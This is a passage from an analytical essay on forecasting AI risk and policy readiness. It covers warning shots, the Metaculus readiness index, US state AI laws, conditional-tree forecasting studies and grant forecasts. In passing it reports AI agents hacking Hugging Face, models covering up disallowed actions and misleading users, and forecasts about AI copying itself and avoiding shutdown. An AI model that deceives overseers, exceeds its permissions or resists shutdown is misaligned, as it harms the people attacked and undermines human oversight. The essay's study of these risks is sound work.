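These effects can change the overall risk in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% without an effective response, and sees a 20% chance of a response that would halve that risk. The overall risk is then 10% × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5), or 9%. A frightening incident raises the chance of a response to 50%. If the incident also leads the funder to double the 10% estimate to 20%, the overall risk rises to 20% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or 15%. If the estimate rises only to 11%, the overall risk falls to about 8%. The overall risk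 increases only if the new estimate is above 12%, and a forecast of how many incidents will happen doesn't show whether it will be.

Separate questions about danger and detection would help. The rate of break-outs in a fixed set of tests helps measure danger. The time between an incident and its discovery, and the share of incidents that the developer finds before the victim does, help measure detection. A drop in the median discovery time from 54 days to one day would be good news regardless of the number of incidents.

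### Do warning shots change policy?

Many critics doubt that a frightening incident will persuade governments to act. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists the conditions an incident must meet to bring about effective action. It must happen early enough to leave time for a response, and be vivid, sudden and surprising. People must blame AI for it and want restraint afterwards instead of more investment, and a workable policy must be ready. After considering AI-caused pandemics, military uses and attacks on critical infrastructure, the essay concludes that a warning shot may never produce an adequate response. It notes that societies have done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic, even though COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths. Expert surveys give this pessimism some support. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* reports that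 AI sceptics in one study barely changed their estimates of extinction risk even for incidents that killed 100,000 people.

Attention doesn't closely follow harm either. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to hack nine Mexican government agencies, exposing large amounts of private data. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes this as the biggest warning shot up to that time and wildly under-reported. The attack on Hugging Face did no major damage but led to a Senate investigation. The obvious difference is that a person directed the Mexican attack. If that explains why the responses differed, counting incidents by damage would be a poor way to predict which ones governments act on.

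Politicians reacted to the Hugging Face attack. The forecasting group Sentinel reported that thirty House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions and that fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve its records. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar cited the attack when they announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. More than 100 companies signed a pledge to act together against AI-driven cyberattacks. OpenAI also paused some of its training, although it had reasons besides the attack.

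Most of these responses took little effort, and 80,000 Hours' list of them, which runs to mid-September, contains no new law. The pledge had no binding commitments. The pledge also fits the essay's prediction that alarm about AI hacking would turn into support for using AI in defence, which does little to slow the development of stronger models. A YouGov poll in September found that half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, but without a comparable figure from before July, we can't tell what effect the attack had on that concern.

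The incidents may also have become too frequent to shock anyone. The essay warns that people get used to a danger that grows gradually, and by late September TechSpot was writing that "almost every new day" brought another story of a rogue agent. But a steady series of incidents keeps the subject in front of legislators longer than a single event would.

Australia may provide a clearer test. The government responded to the Medicare breach with a task force and a rapid review by its agencies, and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Information Age says the breach gave the government "more fuel" for that law, which suggests that ministers were already considering one. If the law passes, a forecast made on 23 September, the day before the public heard about the breach, would have been the best evidence of how much the breach contributed.

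## Policy uptake and the Metaculus readiness index

If Australia passes its planned law, it will join a growing number of governments that have imposed legal AI safety duties. Such laws matter to people who plan for failed alignment because many of their strategies need a government to adopt them. One law is only a small part of a country's readiness, so Metaculus combines forecasts about laws and other milestones into a single number, the AGI 2030 Readiness Index.

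### Asking an oracle

Hickman (2025) explains in *Announcing Indexes* that the most important questions, such as "Will we be ready for AGI when it arrives?", tend to be hard to define precisely. A Metaculus index replaces such a question with several narrower ones and combines the forecasts into a value between −100 and 100.

Metaculus chose the questions for this index at a workshop in November 2024 during The Curve, an AI conference. Participants had to assume that AGI would arrive in 2030 and name three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before then. They then debated which suggestions to keep, looking for questions with uncertain answers and trying to avoid overlap. Finally, each participant distributed ten points among the questions, and the eight with the most points were selected.

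Two questions tied for first place. One was about legislation that would require transparency, third-party audits, and compliance with responsible scaling policies, which are companies' written rules for adding safeguards as their models become more dangerous. The other was about a public list of AI safety incidents. The table shows these two and four others. Metaculus labels the questions on collaboration and evaluations as part of the index. It announced the question on sharing benefits as a late addition, and the expert survey question probably belongs too, since it opened on the same day as the evaluations question.

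| Question | Workshop weight | A Yes or high value is | Latest available forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will legislation require compliance with safety policies, audits and transparency? | Joint highest | Good | Unavailable |
| Will the US government keep a public list of AI safety incidents? | Joint highest | Good | 58.5% (October 2025) |
| Will every frontier lab collaborate with another on safety research? | Lower | Good | 11% (June 2026) |
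| Will any frontier model come out in 2029 without a third-party evaluation? | Lower | Bad | 75% (June 2026) |
| What share of alignment experts will consider alignment techniques sufficient? | Lower | Good | 19.8% (June 2026) |
| Will there be a global mechanism for sharing AI's benefits? | Lower | Good | 0.5% (October 2025) |

Few people made these forecasts. Metaculus' *Will the US government maintain a public list of incidents related to* (2025) had 37 forecasters in October 2025, and Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier* had 51 by June 2026. Forecasters have become more pessimistic about evaluations. On sandman's *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation* (2025), the probability they gave rose from 60% in October 2025 to 75% in June 2026.

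### How far one forecast moves the index

Hickman describes the value as "the weighted average of its component questions". Each question also has a direction, which determines whether a higher forecast raises or lowers the index. The simplest formula that fits this description and fills the scale is:

Index = 100 × Σ wᵢdᵢ(2pᵢ − 1) / Σ wᵢ

Here pᵢ is the forecast for a question, wᵢ is its weight, and dᵢ is 1 if a Yes is good news and −1 if it is bad news. A question at 50% contributes nothing. If every question were certain to turn out well, the index would be 100.

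Suppose the forecast for the legislation question rises from 40% to 60%. The term 2p − 1 rises by 0.4, so the index rises by 40 times that question's share of the total weight. The rise would be 5 points if all eight questions had equal weights, or 8 points if the legislation question had a fifth of the total weight.

One forecast in the index has already swung by more than 20 percentage points. In March 2025, the 25 forecasters on Metaculus' *What percentage of AI alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider alignment* (2025) expected 29.8% of experts to call alignment techniques sufficient. The forecast rose to 40.6% by that September, then fell to 19.8% by June 2026, when 37 people were forecasting. With equal weights, and if Metaculus treats that percentage like a probability, the fall alone would have lowered the index by about 5 points. Someone watching only the index might have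 mistaken this change in a few dozen people's guesses about a 2029 survey for a policy failure.

Strategists planning for a world where alignment fails have another reason to be careful with this question: it raises the index when alignment techniques look more promising, even if nobody is better prepared for their failure. That suits the index's original purpose of measuring readiness in general. But a funder of shutdown plans would do better to remove the question, because those plans matter most if the experts turn out to be pessimistic or wrong.

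The workshop tried to avoid overlap but only partly succeeded. A law that required outside audits and incident reports could raise the forecasts for legislation and the incident list, and make it less likely that a company would release a model without an evaluation. If each of these three forecasts moved 20 points in the good direction, an equally weighted index would rise by 15 points. That may exaggerate the law's value, since the first change partly causes the other two.

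The question about sharing benefits stands at 0.5%, which lowers an equally weighted index by about 12 points and leaves almost no room for the forecast to fall further. Forecasters had reason to be pessimistic, because Metaculus resolved No on an older question about a promise to share extreme profits from AI, *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (AABoyles, 2020). By the workshop's reasoning, a question whose answer is nearly certain is a poor one to put to an oracle, but the index gives this question the same weight however certain its answer becomes.

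### From drivers to signals

Hickman credits conditional trees and issue decomposition as influences. The conditional trees method selects questions by how much their answers would change a forecast of the final outcome. The forecasting company Cultivate Labs developed issue decomposition from techniques that US intelligence analysts use. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) presents it as a combination of scenario planning, which can produce too many possible futures to act on, and probabilistic forecasting, which becomes less accurate over longer periods.

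The method starts with a strategic issue that is too broad to forecast. Analysts identify its drivers, the factors that directly influence it, and divide these into sub-drivers if necessary. For each one, they look for signals, specific events or measurements that show which way it is moving, and turn those into forecasting questions. They then combine the resulting forecasts in a report, a dashboard or an index.

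For a shutdown strategy, the issue might be whether the United States could stop a rogue AI system in 2030. One driver would be the government's legal authority, and one of its sub-drivers would be whether officials can demand information from companies. A suitable signal would be a law requiring developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours. A second driver, the technical ability to stop the chips, would need separate signals, such as the results of shutdown drills.

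The RAND Forecasting Initiative has worked with similar signals. Its question *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* asked about a federal AI law before 2026. *Issue Campaigns combine stakeholder and crowd judgment to inform complex policy issues* describes choosing questions for a larger project by interviewing and surveying people with a stake in the issue. Metaculus had also tried something close to decomposition with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. They sketched four possible worlds in 2030 that differed in how fast AI advanced and how much labs and countries cooperated, then asked experts what would push events toward each one.

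The readiness workshop skipped most of these steps and went straight to signals. This was faster and didn't require participants to agree on what "readiness" meant, but the results don't show which part of readiness has improved. With a full decomposition, a funder could see forecasts about legal authority rising while those about technical ability stayed flat, and move money accordingly. None of the six questions in the table concerns the ability to stop a running system. Analysts who had listed the drivers first would probably have noticed that omission.

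A later method from RAND and Metaculus includes steps that the readiness index lacks. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman, starts from scenarios, breaks them into drivers and signals, and keeps the questions with the highest value of information, meaning those whose answers would most change the larger forecast. The method also calls for revisiting the whole structure when a question resolves surprisingly. The readiness index has no such review, although legislation has already given Metaculus a reason to conduct one.

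### Whether three state laws would count

When the workshop met, no American state had a law of the kind its participants wanted. California's legislature had passed a demanding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Since then, three states have enacted narrower laws for developers of the most powerful models. The table compares these laws with the duties in the workshop's legislation question.

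| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a written safety policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Undergo independent audits | No | No | Yes, annually from 2028 |
| Publish safety information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Law takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

If one law has to contain all three duties, the California and New York laws fall short because neither requires audits. The Illinois law contains all three. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that audits under the Illinois law must confirm that companies comply with their own published standards. Hickman's announcement describes the duties but doesn't specify whether a state law is enough. If it is, the workshop's joint first choice has nearly come true, and the main remaining doubt is whether the Illinois law will survive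 until 2030. If the law must be federal, none of these state laws counts.

Whether state laws count could matter more to the index than years of campaigning. If forecasters would give a 90% probability with state laws counted and 20% without them, the difference would be 17.5 points on the index, assuming equal weights.

Illinois could also lose its law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but Congress could override them more securely, as the State of AI Report's *Federal vs State AI Regulation* explains. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* argues that Republicans would probably have to include some substantive federal AI policy in a bill overriding state laws to win enough Democratic votes in the Senate. The institute expects that most likely no such bill will pass. If one did, it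 could replace Illinois's audit requirement with a weaker federal duty. A question about whether Congress had adopted an AI safety requirement would then resolve Yes, even though the same law had removed the strongest existing requirement.

The laws most likely to produce a Yes may be the ones that require companies to change the least. The think tank CSIS compared state and foreign rules in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and none of the duties in the table requires that.

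Modest laws are still useful because they bind developers that would not have published a safety policy voluntarily, and make it harder for others to abandon theirs when competition gets tougher. They also formally cover the relevant danger. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* lists evading a developer's control among the dangerous capabilities in California's law, which addresses catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. But an auditor in Illinois checks a company against the company's own standards, so a developer with a weak policy could pass every audit and one with an ambitious policy could fail.

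### A federal rule in 2026

Policy uptake is harder to achieve at the federal level. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* asks whether a law or executive order will introduce at least one new AI safety requirement for private developers or deployers during 2026. Mandatory evaluations, incident reports and limits on deployment would count, but the requirement must apply because of a model's general capability or its status as a general-purpose model. Rules for a particular use or audience therefore don't qualify, nor do rules about privacy, copyright or government purchasing.

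Manifold's copy of the question stood at 37% in January, with only three traders, and at 26% in May, with 34. Metaculus' own forecast was 23% in June and 21% in July, by which time 820 people had taken part. The July figure is the latest available. There is no sign that a qualifying law or order had appeared by early December, with less than four weeks left. The July forecast's Brier score will be 0.04 if none appears and 0.62 if one does.

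The approaching deadline pulls this forecast down, as it did the one on a company pause, and could explain the whole decline. A 37% chance spread evenly over the eleven and a half months after mid-January is about 4% per month. If that monthly chance never changed, the forecast would be 26% in mid-May, 23% in mid-June and 20% in mid-July, almost exactly the numbers above. The steady decline therefore does not necessarily reflect a loss of confidence in Washington.

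The price also jumped during the decline. In May, an automated trader on Manifold reported that it had risen by about 12 points, to 31%, after news that the White House was studying an order to vet AI models before release. The bot had previously estimated 12%. It asked a language model with web access for a new estimate, got 45%, and switched its small bet from No to Yes. Part of its reasoning was wrong, because it also cited progress on the GUARD Act, a Senate bill about age checks and disclosures for chatbots, which applies only to a particular application and audience.

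By July, Metaculus forecasters cited a "watered down" executive order as a reason for doubt. As a reason for optimism, they cited a report that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of a new model. That request could have had more effect on safety than a minor reporting rule, but it could not produce a Yes by itself because only a requirement meets the criteria.

A question with a later deadline is better for spotting a change in expectations, because a few months' delay matters less. Metaculus also asks whether the United States will mandate safety checks for AI models by law, regulation or executive order before 20 January 2029. The forecast was 35% in August 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). It then rose 9 points, from 25% in October to 34% the following June, while the forecast for 2026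 fell as its deadline approached. A funder who followed only the 2026 forecast might have given up on federal policy while forecasters were becoming more hopeful about it.

Congress had stronger proposals to consider. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill text dated 22 July, treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, without California's condition that someone be killed or injured. A reporting duty based on that definition would probably have been enough for a Yes, but so would a much weaker one. A funder therefore could not judge from a Yes alone whether the federal government had become better prepared for failed alignment.

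### Reading the index

An index makes it easier to follow several slow developments at once, and it makes people's priorities explicit enough to argue about. Hickman welcomes that argument, writing that "it would be a sorry index that received no push-back". She notes that the weights can come from a calculation of each question's value or can be "completely 'vibes-based'". The workshop's weights are votes that show what one group of conference participants thought was informative in 2024, and nobody has tested them against outcomes.

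The weights can decide whether the index rises or falls. The forecast that a company will skip an outside evaluation rose by 15 points. Suppose the legislation forecast had risen by 20 points over the same period. With equal weights, the index would rise by 1.25 points. It would rise by 5.6 points if the legislation question had twice the weight of each of the others, and fall by 1.3 points if it had half their weight. A funder can run this check with any weights that seem reasonable, and should ignore movements whose direction depends on the choice.

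Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* avoids some of these difficulties. Its value was the plain average of 39 probabilities, so there were no weights to dispute, although somebody still had to choose the questions. Metaculus filled in results for 2021 to 2024, so readers can compare the present level with the past. The questions cover two-year periods, so forecasters find out fairly soon how well they did. Metaculus also planned to compare its forecasts with surveys of political scientists. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* says the index has an advantage over older democracy indexes, which rely on expert opinion and so are unlikely to convince a sceptic. The readiness index has no comparable history, and the questions in its table won't resolve until around 2030. This would make a value of −40 hard to interpret, and a change from −40 to −35 only slightly easier.

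Even a clear rise in the index would not show which strategy caused it. Better laws, friendlier relations between labs and good news about alignment can each add the same 5 points. The separate forecasts show which milestone moved, but several causes may have moved it. Dates can sometimes rule one out. Illinois' governor signed the audit law on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face, so the attack can't explain the law. Campaigners, earlier incidents and companies that were already publishing safety policies remain possible explanations, and neither the index nor the legislation forecast shows how much each contributed.

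## Finding milestones that change forecasts of catastrophe

Conference participants set the readiness index's weights by vote. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to calculate which milestones matter by asking people how far each one would move their own forecast of an AI catastrophe. Its two studies, from 2022 to 2024, are the most direct attempt so far to check whether a milestone is connected to catastrophe, but they measure only what forecasters believe about that connection.

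### From interviews to questions

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 specialists in AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records on short-range questions. The "ultimate question" was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as a world population below 5,000. Thirteen of the specialists put the risk above 10%.

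Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer asked for an estimate on the ultimate question, then asked what could happen by 2030 that would raise it most. Suggestions had to be at least 10% likely. The interviewee picked the best one, gave a new estimate assuming it had happened, and then repeated the exercise for later dates, usually 2050 and 2070. This produced a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event changes the probability of what follows. The institute offered $1,000 for any idea that ended up among the most valuable, but interviewees still tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events.

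Staff turned the ideas into 75 questions. One specialist, for example, worried about AI systems locking people out of some important part of their lives. The resulting question resolves Yes if AI systems do any of five things by 2030, including stopping at least 5% of a democracy's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election or cutting 1% of a country's population off from their money for a year.

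Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and staff used these answers and other ratings to choose a shortlist. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, while eleven worried experts answered three or six each. For every question, people gave the chance of the event and the chance of extinction if it happened. Their chance of extinction if it did not happen could then be calculated, because a person's overall estimate must equal the average of the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is. Many found these forecasts hard at first. Someone who puts extinction at 1% and a milestone at 20% can't put extinction after that milestone above 5%, and people were asked to revise answers that broke this rule.

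### Calculating value of information

To calculate a question's value of information (VOI), the study measures how far each answer would move the forecast of extinction. It uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If U is the catastrophe and C is the milestone, then:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

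Here p is the old forecast and q is the new one. D is zero when they are equal and grows as they move apart. The logarithms are to base 10.

Suppose a forecaster puts catastrophe at 10%. A certain milestone has a one in six chance of happening. It would raise the forecast to 20%, and its absence would lower the forecast to 8%. These numbers are consistent, since 1/6 × 20% + 5/6 × 8% = 10%. The calculation then has three steps:

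- If the milestone happens, D = 0.2 log(0.2/0.1) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.9) = 0.0193.
- If it does not, D = 0.08 log(0.08/0.1) + 0.92 log(0.92/0.9) = 0.0010.
- Weighting these by their chances gives VOI = 0.0193/6 + 0.0010 × 5/6 = 0.0041.

We can judge that number by comparing it with the most anyone could learn, which is whether the catastrophe will happen. For a forecast of 10%, this maximum is −0.1 log 0.1 − 0.9 log 0.9, or 0.141. The milestone's VOI is 2.9% of that, so learning its outcome would remove about 2.9% of the forecaster's uncertainty on average. A more frightening event can score lower if it is unlikely. An event that had a 1% chance of happening and would raise the forecast to 50% would score only 1.6%.

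Wentworth wanted questions whose answers would change plans, but the formula measures changes in belief. A funder who would pay for shutdown drills at either 8% or 20% risk has no practical use for this milestone, even if its VOI is high.

### The highest-ranked questions

The table gives each question's average VOI as a percentage of the maximum. On average, the superforecasters gave extinction a 0.25% probability and the experts gave it 16.8%.

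| Question | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI kill over a million people, unintended by any human, and the response be ineffective? | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| Will AI systems shut many people out of voting, travel, money or similar? | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Will revenue from deep learning double every two years? | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Will developers try to disable an AI after it seeks power? | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
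| Will experts consider extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap? | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Will a top lab's AI behave deceptively? | 2030 | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| Will AI investment be high, alignment hard and political attention low? | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| Will the world still have no aligned AGI? | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

McCaslin and colleagues describe three of these milestones as warning shots, those about AI shutting people out, seeking power and deceiving. The superforecasters mostly wanted to see concrete harm before they worried more, while the experts cared more about whether alignment was working.

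For comparison, the superforecasters rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the thirteen interview questions scored higher than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The highest-scoring popular question, on whether OpenAI would announce a solution to aligning superintelligence, scored 0.28%. The popular question closest to a failure-world strategy, on restricting computing power, scored 0.13%.

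The comparison favors the interviews, because staff had picked most of the shortlist for its high ratings but the popular questions only for their popularity. The two shortlisted questions chosen at random from the lower-rated half of the pool scored 0.26% and 0.02%, about the same as the popular ones. Much of the shortlist's advantage may therefore come from filtering questions by rating, which a forecasting site could do without 24 interviews.

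One forecaster can also dominate an average of eight. The question about shutting people out averaged 3.55% mostly because of one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. That person's score was 25% of the maximum, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. None of the differences between individual questions in the table was statistically significant.

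The experts expected to learn far more from distant milestones than from near ones. Their scores averaged 5.9% for questions resolving in 2040 or later and 0.63% for those resolving by 2030. The difference was statistically significant, though it comes from a handful of people. This result is a problem for anyone who wants quick feedback, such as a funder choosing next year's grants, who can use only the near milestones.

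### Two camps look for a question

The institute had also brought together people who disagreed about AI to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this adversarial collaboration, in which opponents jointly look for evidence that would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, by 2100. The median initial forecast was 0.1% among the eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 25% among the eleven concerned participants, all specialists.

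Members of the two camps debated online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. They and the staff proposed about 250 questions. The institute collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and developed a few into longer exercises. By the end, the camps' median forecasts were 0.12% and 20%. The camps could describe each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

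The short-term question expected to do most to reduce disagreement between concerned participants and sceptics was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median concerned participant thought this 25% likely and the median sceptic 1%. A Yes would raise the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%, while a No would slightly lower the concerned group's forecast. The answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

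The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped for more, but its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* points out that if a single question could be expected to remove most of a disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less. A sceptic who thinks a finding is 1% likely can't expect to learn much from checking for it.

Each camp's most informative question for 2030 was about its own peers. The sceptics' question was whether the median superforecaster would put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, and the concerned camp's was whether respected alignment researchers would change their minds. These are reasonable choices, since a change of mind among careful people suggests something important has happened, but a funder can't learn from them what to watch for or what to build.

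Several of the other questions covered milestones that failure-world strategists care about. The table gives each camp's median answers, with the concerned camp first.

| Milestone by 2030 | Chance of milestone | Concerned: risk if Yes / if No | Sceptics: risk if Yes / if No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A six-month pause | 5% / 3% | 9% / 21.75% | 0.09% / 0.10% |
| The US requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
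| An international AI safety body includes the US and China | 25% / 15% | 17% / 22.22% | 0.10% / 0.12% |
| Developers try to disable a power-seeking AI | 30% / 5% | 30% / 17.78% | 0.20% / 0.12% |

The concerned camp thought the risk would be less than half as high with a pause as without one. But the pause question's median value of information (VOI) in that camp was only 0.27% of the maximum, mainly because hardly anyone expected a pause. The camps disagreed widely about whether the US would require testing, but the median member of each thought required testing would make no difference to the risk.

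The last row shows why such a table is not a list of things to fund. The forecast risk of catastrophe is higher if a power-seeking AI is disabled, because that would reveal that such an AI exists. If we read the numbers as cause and effect, they would be a reason to leave it running. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that most participants considered everything a milestone would reveal about the world, not just what it would cause. The same caution applies to the pause, since governments and companies that agree to one may already be taking the danger seriously in other ways.

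### Whether anyone has changed their mind

Most of the short-term questions have deadlines in 2030. McCaslin and colleagues suggested surveying their participants again as the answers become known, to see whether they had changed their forecasts in the way they predicted. There is no sign that anyone has surveyed the participants of either study again since 2024.

Events may already have met the criteria for the deception question, which resolves Yes if a top lab publicly reports that a state-of-the-art model it created engaged in deceptive behaviour, "or something equivalent". In 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team reported that Claude and other systems had tried to cover up disallowed actions, and OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which had misled users about its actions. The superforecasters had put the chance of a Yes by 2030 at 32%, and the experts had put it at 66%. A Yes would multiply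 the superforecasters' risk estimates by 3.2 on average and the experts' by 1.1. The institute could now ask both groups whether their estimates have risen this much.

The question about disabling a power-seeking AI is harder to resolve. Its list of power-seeking behaviours includes hacking, which OpenAI's agents did in July, but the question also requires developers to try to "disable or destroy" the system. OpenAI restricted what its strongest models could do and later stopped a training run by hand, but a strict judge could count both actions as pauses rather than attempts to disable the system.

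Criteria for self-copying AI may cause similar trouble. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement couldn't tell whether one criterion only required surviving copies to restart the others or required the system to break into secured private computing clusters, which would be much harder.

Some forecasters have changed their estimates, but not in a way that tests the predictions. Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the superforecasters in the conditional trees study roughly quadrupled their forecasts of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Five others didn't change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in those months, or simply thinking through scenarios, could have caused the increases. If a forecast can quadruple for unclear reasons, a tripling after a warning shot would be weak evidence that the warning shot caused it.

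In the adversarial collaboration, six concerned participants lowered their forecasts within two months, and three of them cited policy responses to AI. One cut their forecast from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown seemed more likely. So political news can greatly change concerned people's forecasts, although the median concerned participant expected to learn nothing from a US testing requirement.

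Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) is a public version of the experiment that is easier to follow. It asks visitors to forecast extinction, four of the most informative milestones, and extinction with and without each milestone. When a milestone resolves, anyone can check whether the crowd's forecast of extinction moves to match the conditional forecast. The test is imperfect because other news may arrive in the same week and the crowd's membership changes, but it doesn't require a new survey.

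### If alignment has already failed

Both studies examine how a milestone changes the overall chance of catastrophe. Someone planning for a world where alignment fails needs to know how the milestone changes the chance of catastrophe given that failure, and the two effects can be very different.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that catastrophe can happen only if alignment fails. A forecaster thinks that without a tested national shutdown system, alignment has a 20% chance of failing and a failure has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the overall risk is 10% (20% × 50%). With such a system, the forecaster thinks a failure would end in catastrophe only 40% of the time. But governments will probably build one only if AI has begun to look dangerous, so the forecaster puts the chance of failure in that case at 25%. The overall risk is again 10% (25% × 40%). The institute's formula therefore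 gives the shutdown system a VOI of zero, and a funder who ranked milestones by VOI would drop it, even though the forecaster thinks catastrophe is ten percentage points less likely with the system if alignment fails.

Neither study collected forecasts of this kind, and if anyone else has published any, they are hard to find. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a later pilot with the institute, but that pilot was about what would happen if AI sped up AI research.

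Some existing questions come close. The one about having no aligned AGI by 2070 covers worlds where alignment fails, but it also resolves Yes if nobody has built AGI. That probably explains why the superforecasters, on average, thought extinction less likely after a Yes. The question that combines heavy investment, hard alignment and little political attention comes closer. The experts gave it a 19% chance, and a Yes would multiply their estimates of the risk by 4.2 on average. This suggests how dangerous they think an unprepared world would be, but not how much safer it would become if a government started to prepare.

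The superforecasters' top question comes closer still, because it includes the response to a disaster. But a No could mean either that AI never killed a million people or that it did and governments responded well. The version on Manifold separates these cases, because forecasters estimate the chance that the policy response will be insufficient if AI kills more than a million people before 2050. Strategists would still need to know how much a good response would reduce the risk of extinction.

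The institute already has a suitable format. In a follow-up survey, seven superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction for all sixteen combinations of Yes and No on four top questions. They put the risk at 10.7 times their original estimate if all four turned out badly, and 0.3 times if none did. A survey about worlds where alignment fails could fix one of the four answers by telling forecasters to assume that a leading developer has confirmed that its most capable model is pursuing its own goals and resisting correction. The other three questions could be whether the major developers have paused training, whether an unannounced shutdown drill has succeeded, and whether the United States and China have a working emergency channel. Estimates for the eight remaining combinations would show which preparations forecasters think matter most, and whether they think a pause would help much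 without a way to enforce it.

*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing the structure of someone else's model and filling in one's own probabilities. This could involve more people, since it is easier to correct a flawed model than to build one. A funder could publish a rough probability tree for a world where alignment fails and ask critics to change the numbers.

The answers might also divide people differently. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration doubted that AI systems would often develop goals that could lead to human extinction. They also thought that killing everyone would remain difficult and that society would respond fairly well to danger. Assuming that alignment has failed removes much of the first disagreement but leaves the other two, on which containment and emergency planning depend. A sceptic who puts the overall risk at 0.1% might still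 put it at 20% if alignment failed, and might agree with a concerned opponent about which preparations would lower it. Such forecasts couldn't be scored unless the assumed failure happened, so trust in them would have to rest on the forecasters' reasons.

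## Forecasting what a grant would change

A funder considering a grant to a strategy for a world where AI alignment fails would like to know how much the money would raise the chance of reaching the next milestone, such as a list of lawmakers' signatures or a government's use of a new tool. In August 2026, FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* offered such estimates for 18 AI safety proposals at three levels of funding. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total. FutureSearch sells the AI forecaster it used, so the study also advertises its product, and its claims about accuracy need independent support.

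### One outcome for eighteen proposals

Every forecast was about whether a named outside actor would, by the end of 2028, take a publicly recorded action that staked something on work the project produced after 1 August 2026. FutureSearch chose the actor and action to suit each proposal. For ControlAI, which asks politicians to back limits on AI, a sitting parliamentarian must sign a public statement. For Transluce, an AI company or government institute must document its use of Transluce's tools in an official evaluation. Passing citations and social media posts don't count.

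FutureSearch concedes that donors care about impact. But impact is hard to measure, and people disagree even about the value of a law that passes. Uptake is easier to observe, and it suggests that someone outside the project found the work valuable. It also puts advocacy, research and journalism on a roughly common scale.

That scale favours work meant for public view. A ministry that adopts a shutdown plan may keep it secret, and a good plan may sit unused until an emergency. FutureSearch left out proposals that didn't fit the outcome, including a community workspace and a debate show. Strict criteria also exclude some successes by the projects it kept. Under FutureSearch's rationale, PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of stronger AI, needs ten members of Congress to sign one letter that it organised. Signatures on a separate treaty letter don't count towards the ten, and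 neither do co-sponsors of a bill.

In late July, FutureSearch's research tool and four AI agents searched for proposals and found about two dozen open requests. The final 18 had funding goals between $50,000 and $2.9 million. For each one, the forecaster considered what would happen if a donor gave nothing, part of the remaining goal, or all of it. It ran an average of 78 searches per proposal and did not contact any applicants. The table shows six of the results. The last column is the full request divided by the gain in percentage points.

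| Proposal | Outcome by the end of 2028 | Full request | Chance with no grant | Chance with full grant | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 lawmakers outside the US on its statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | $32,000 |
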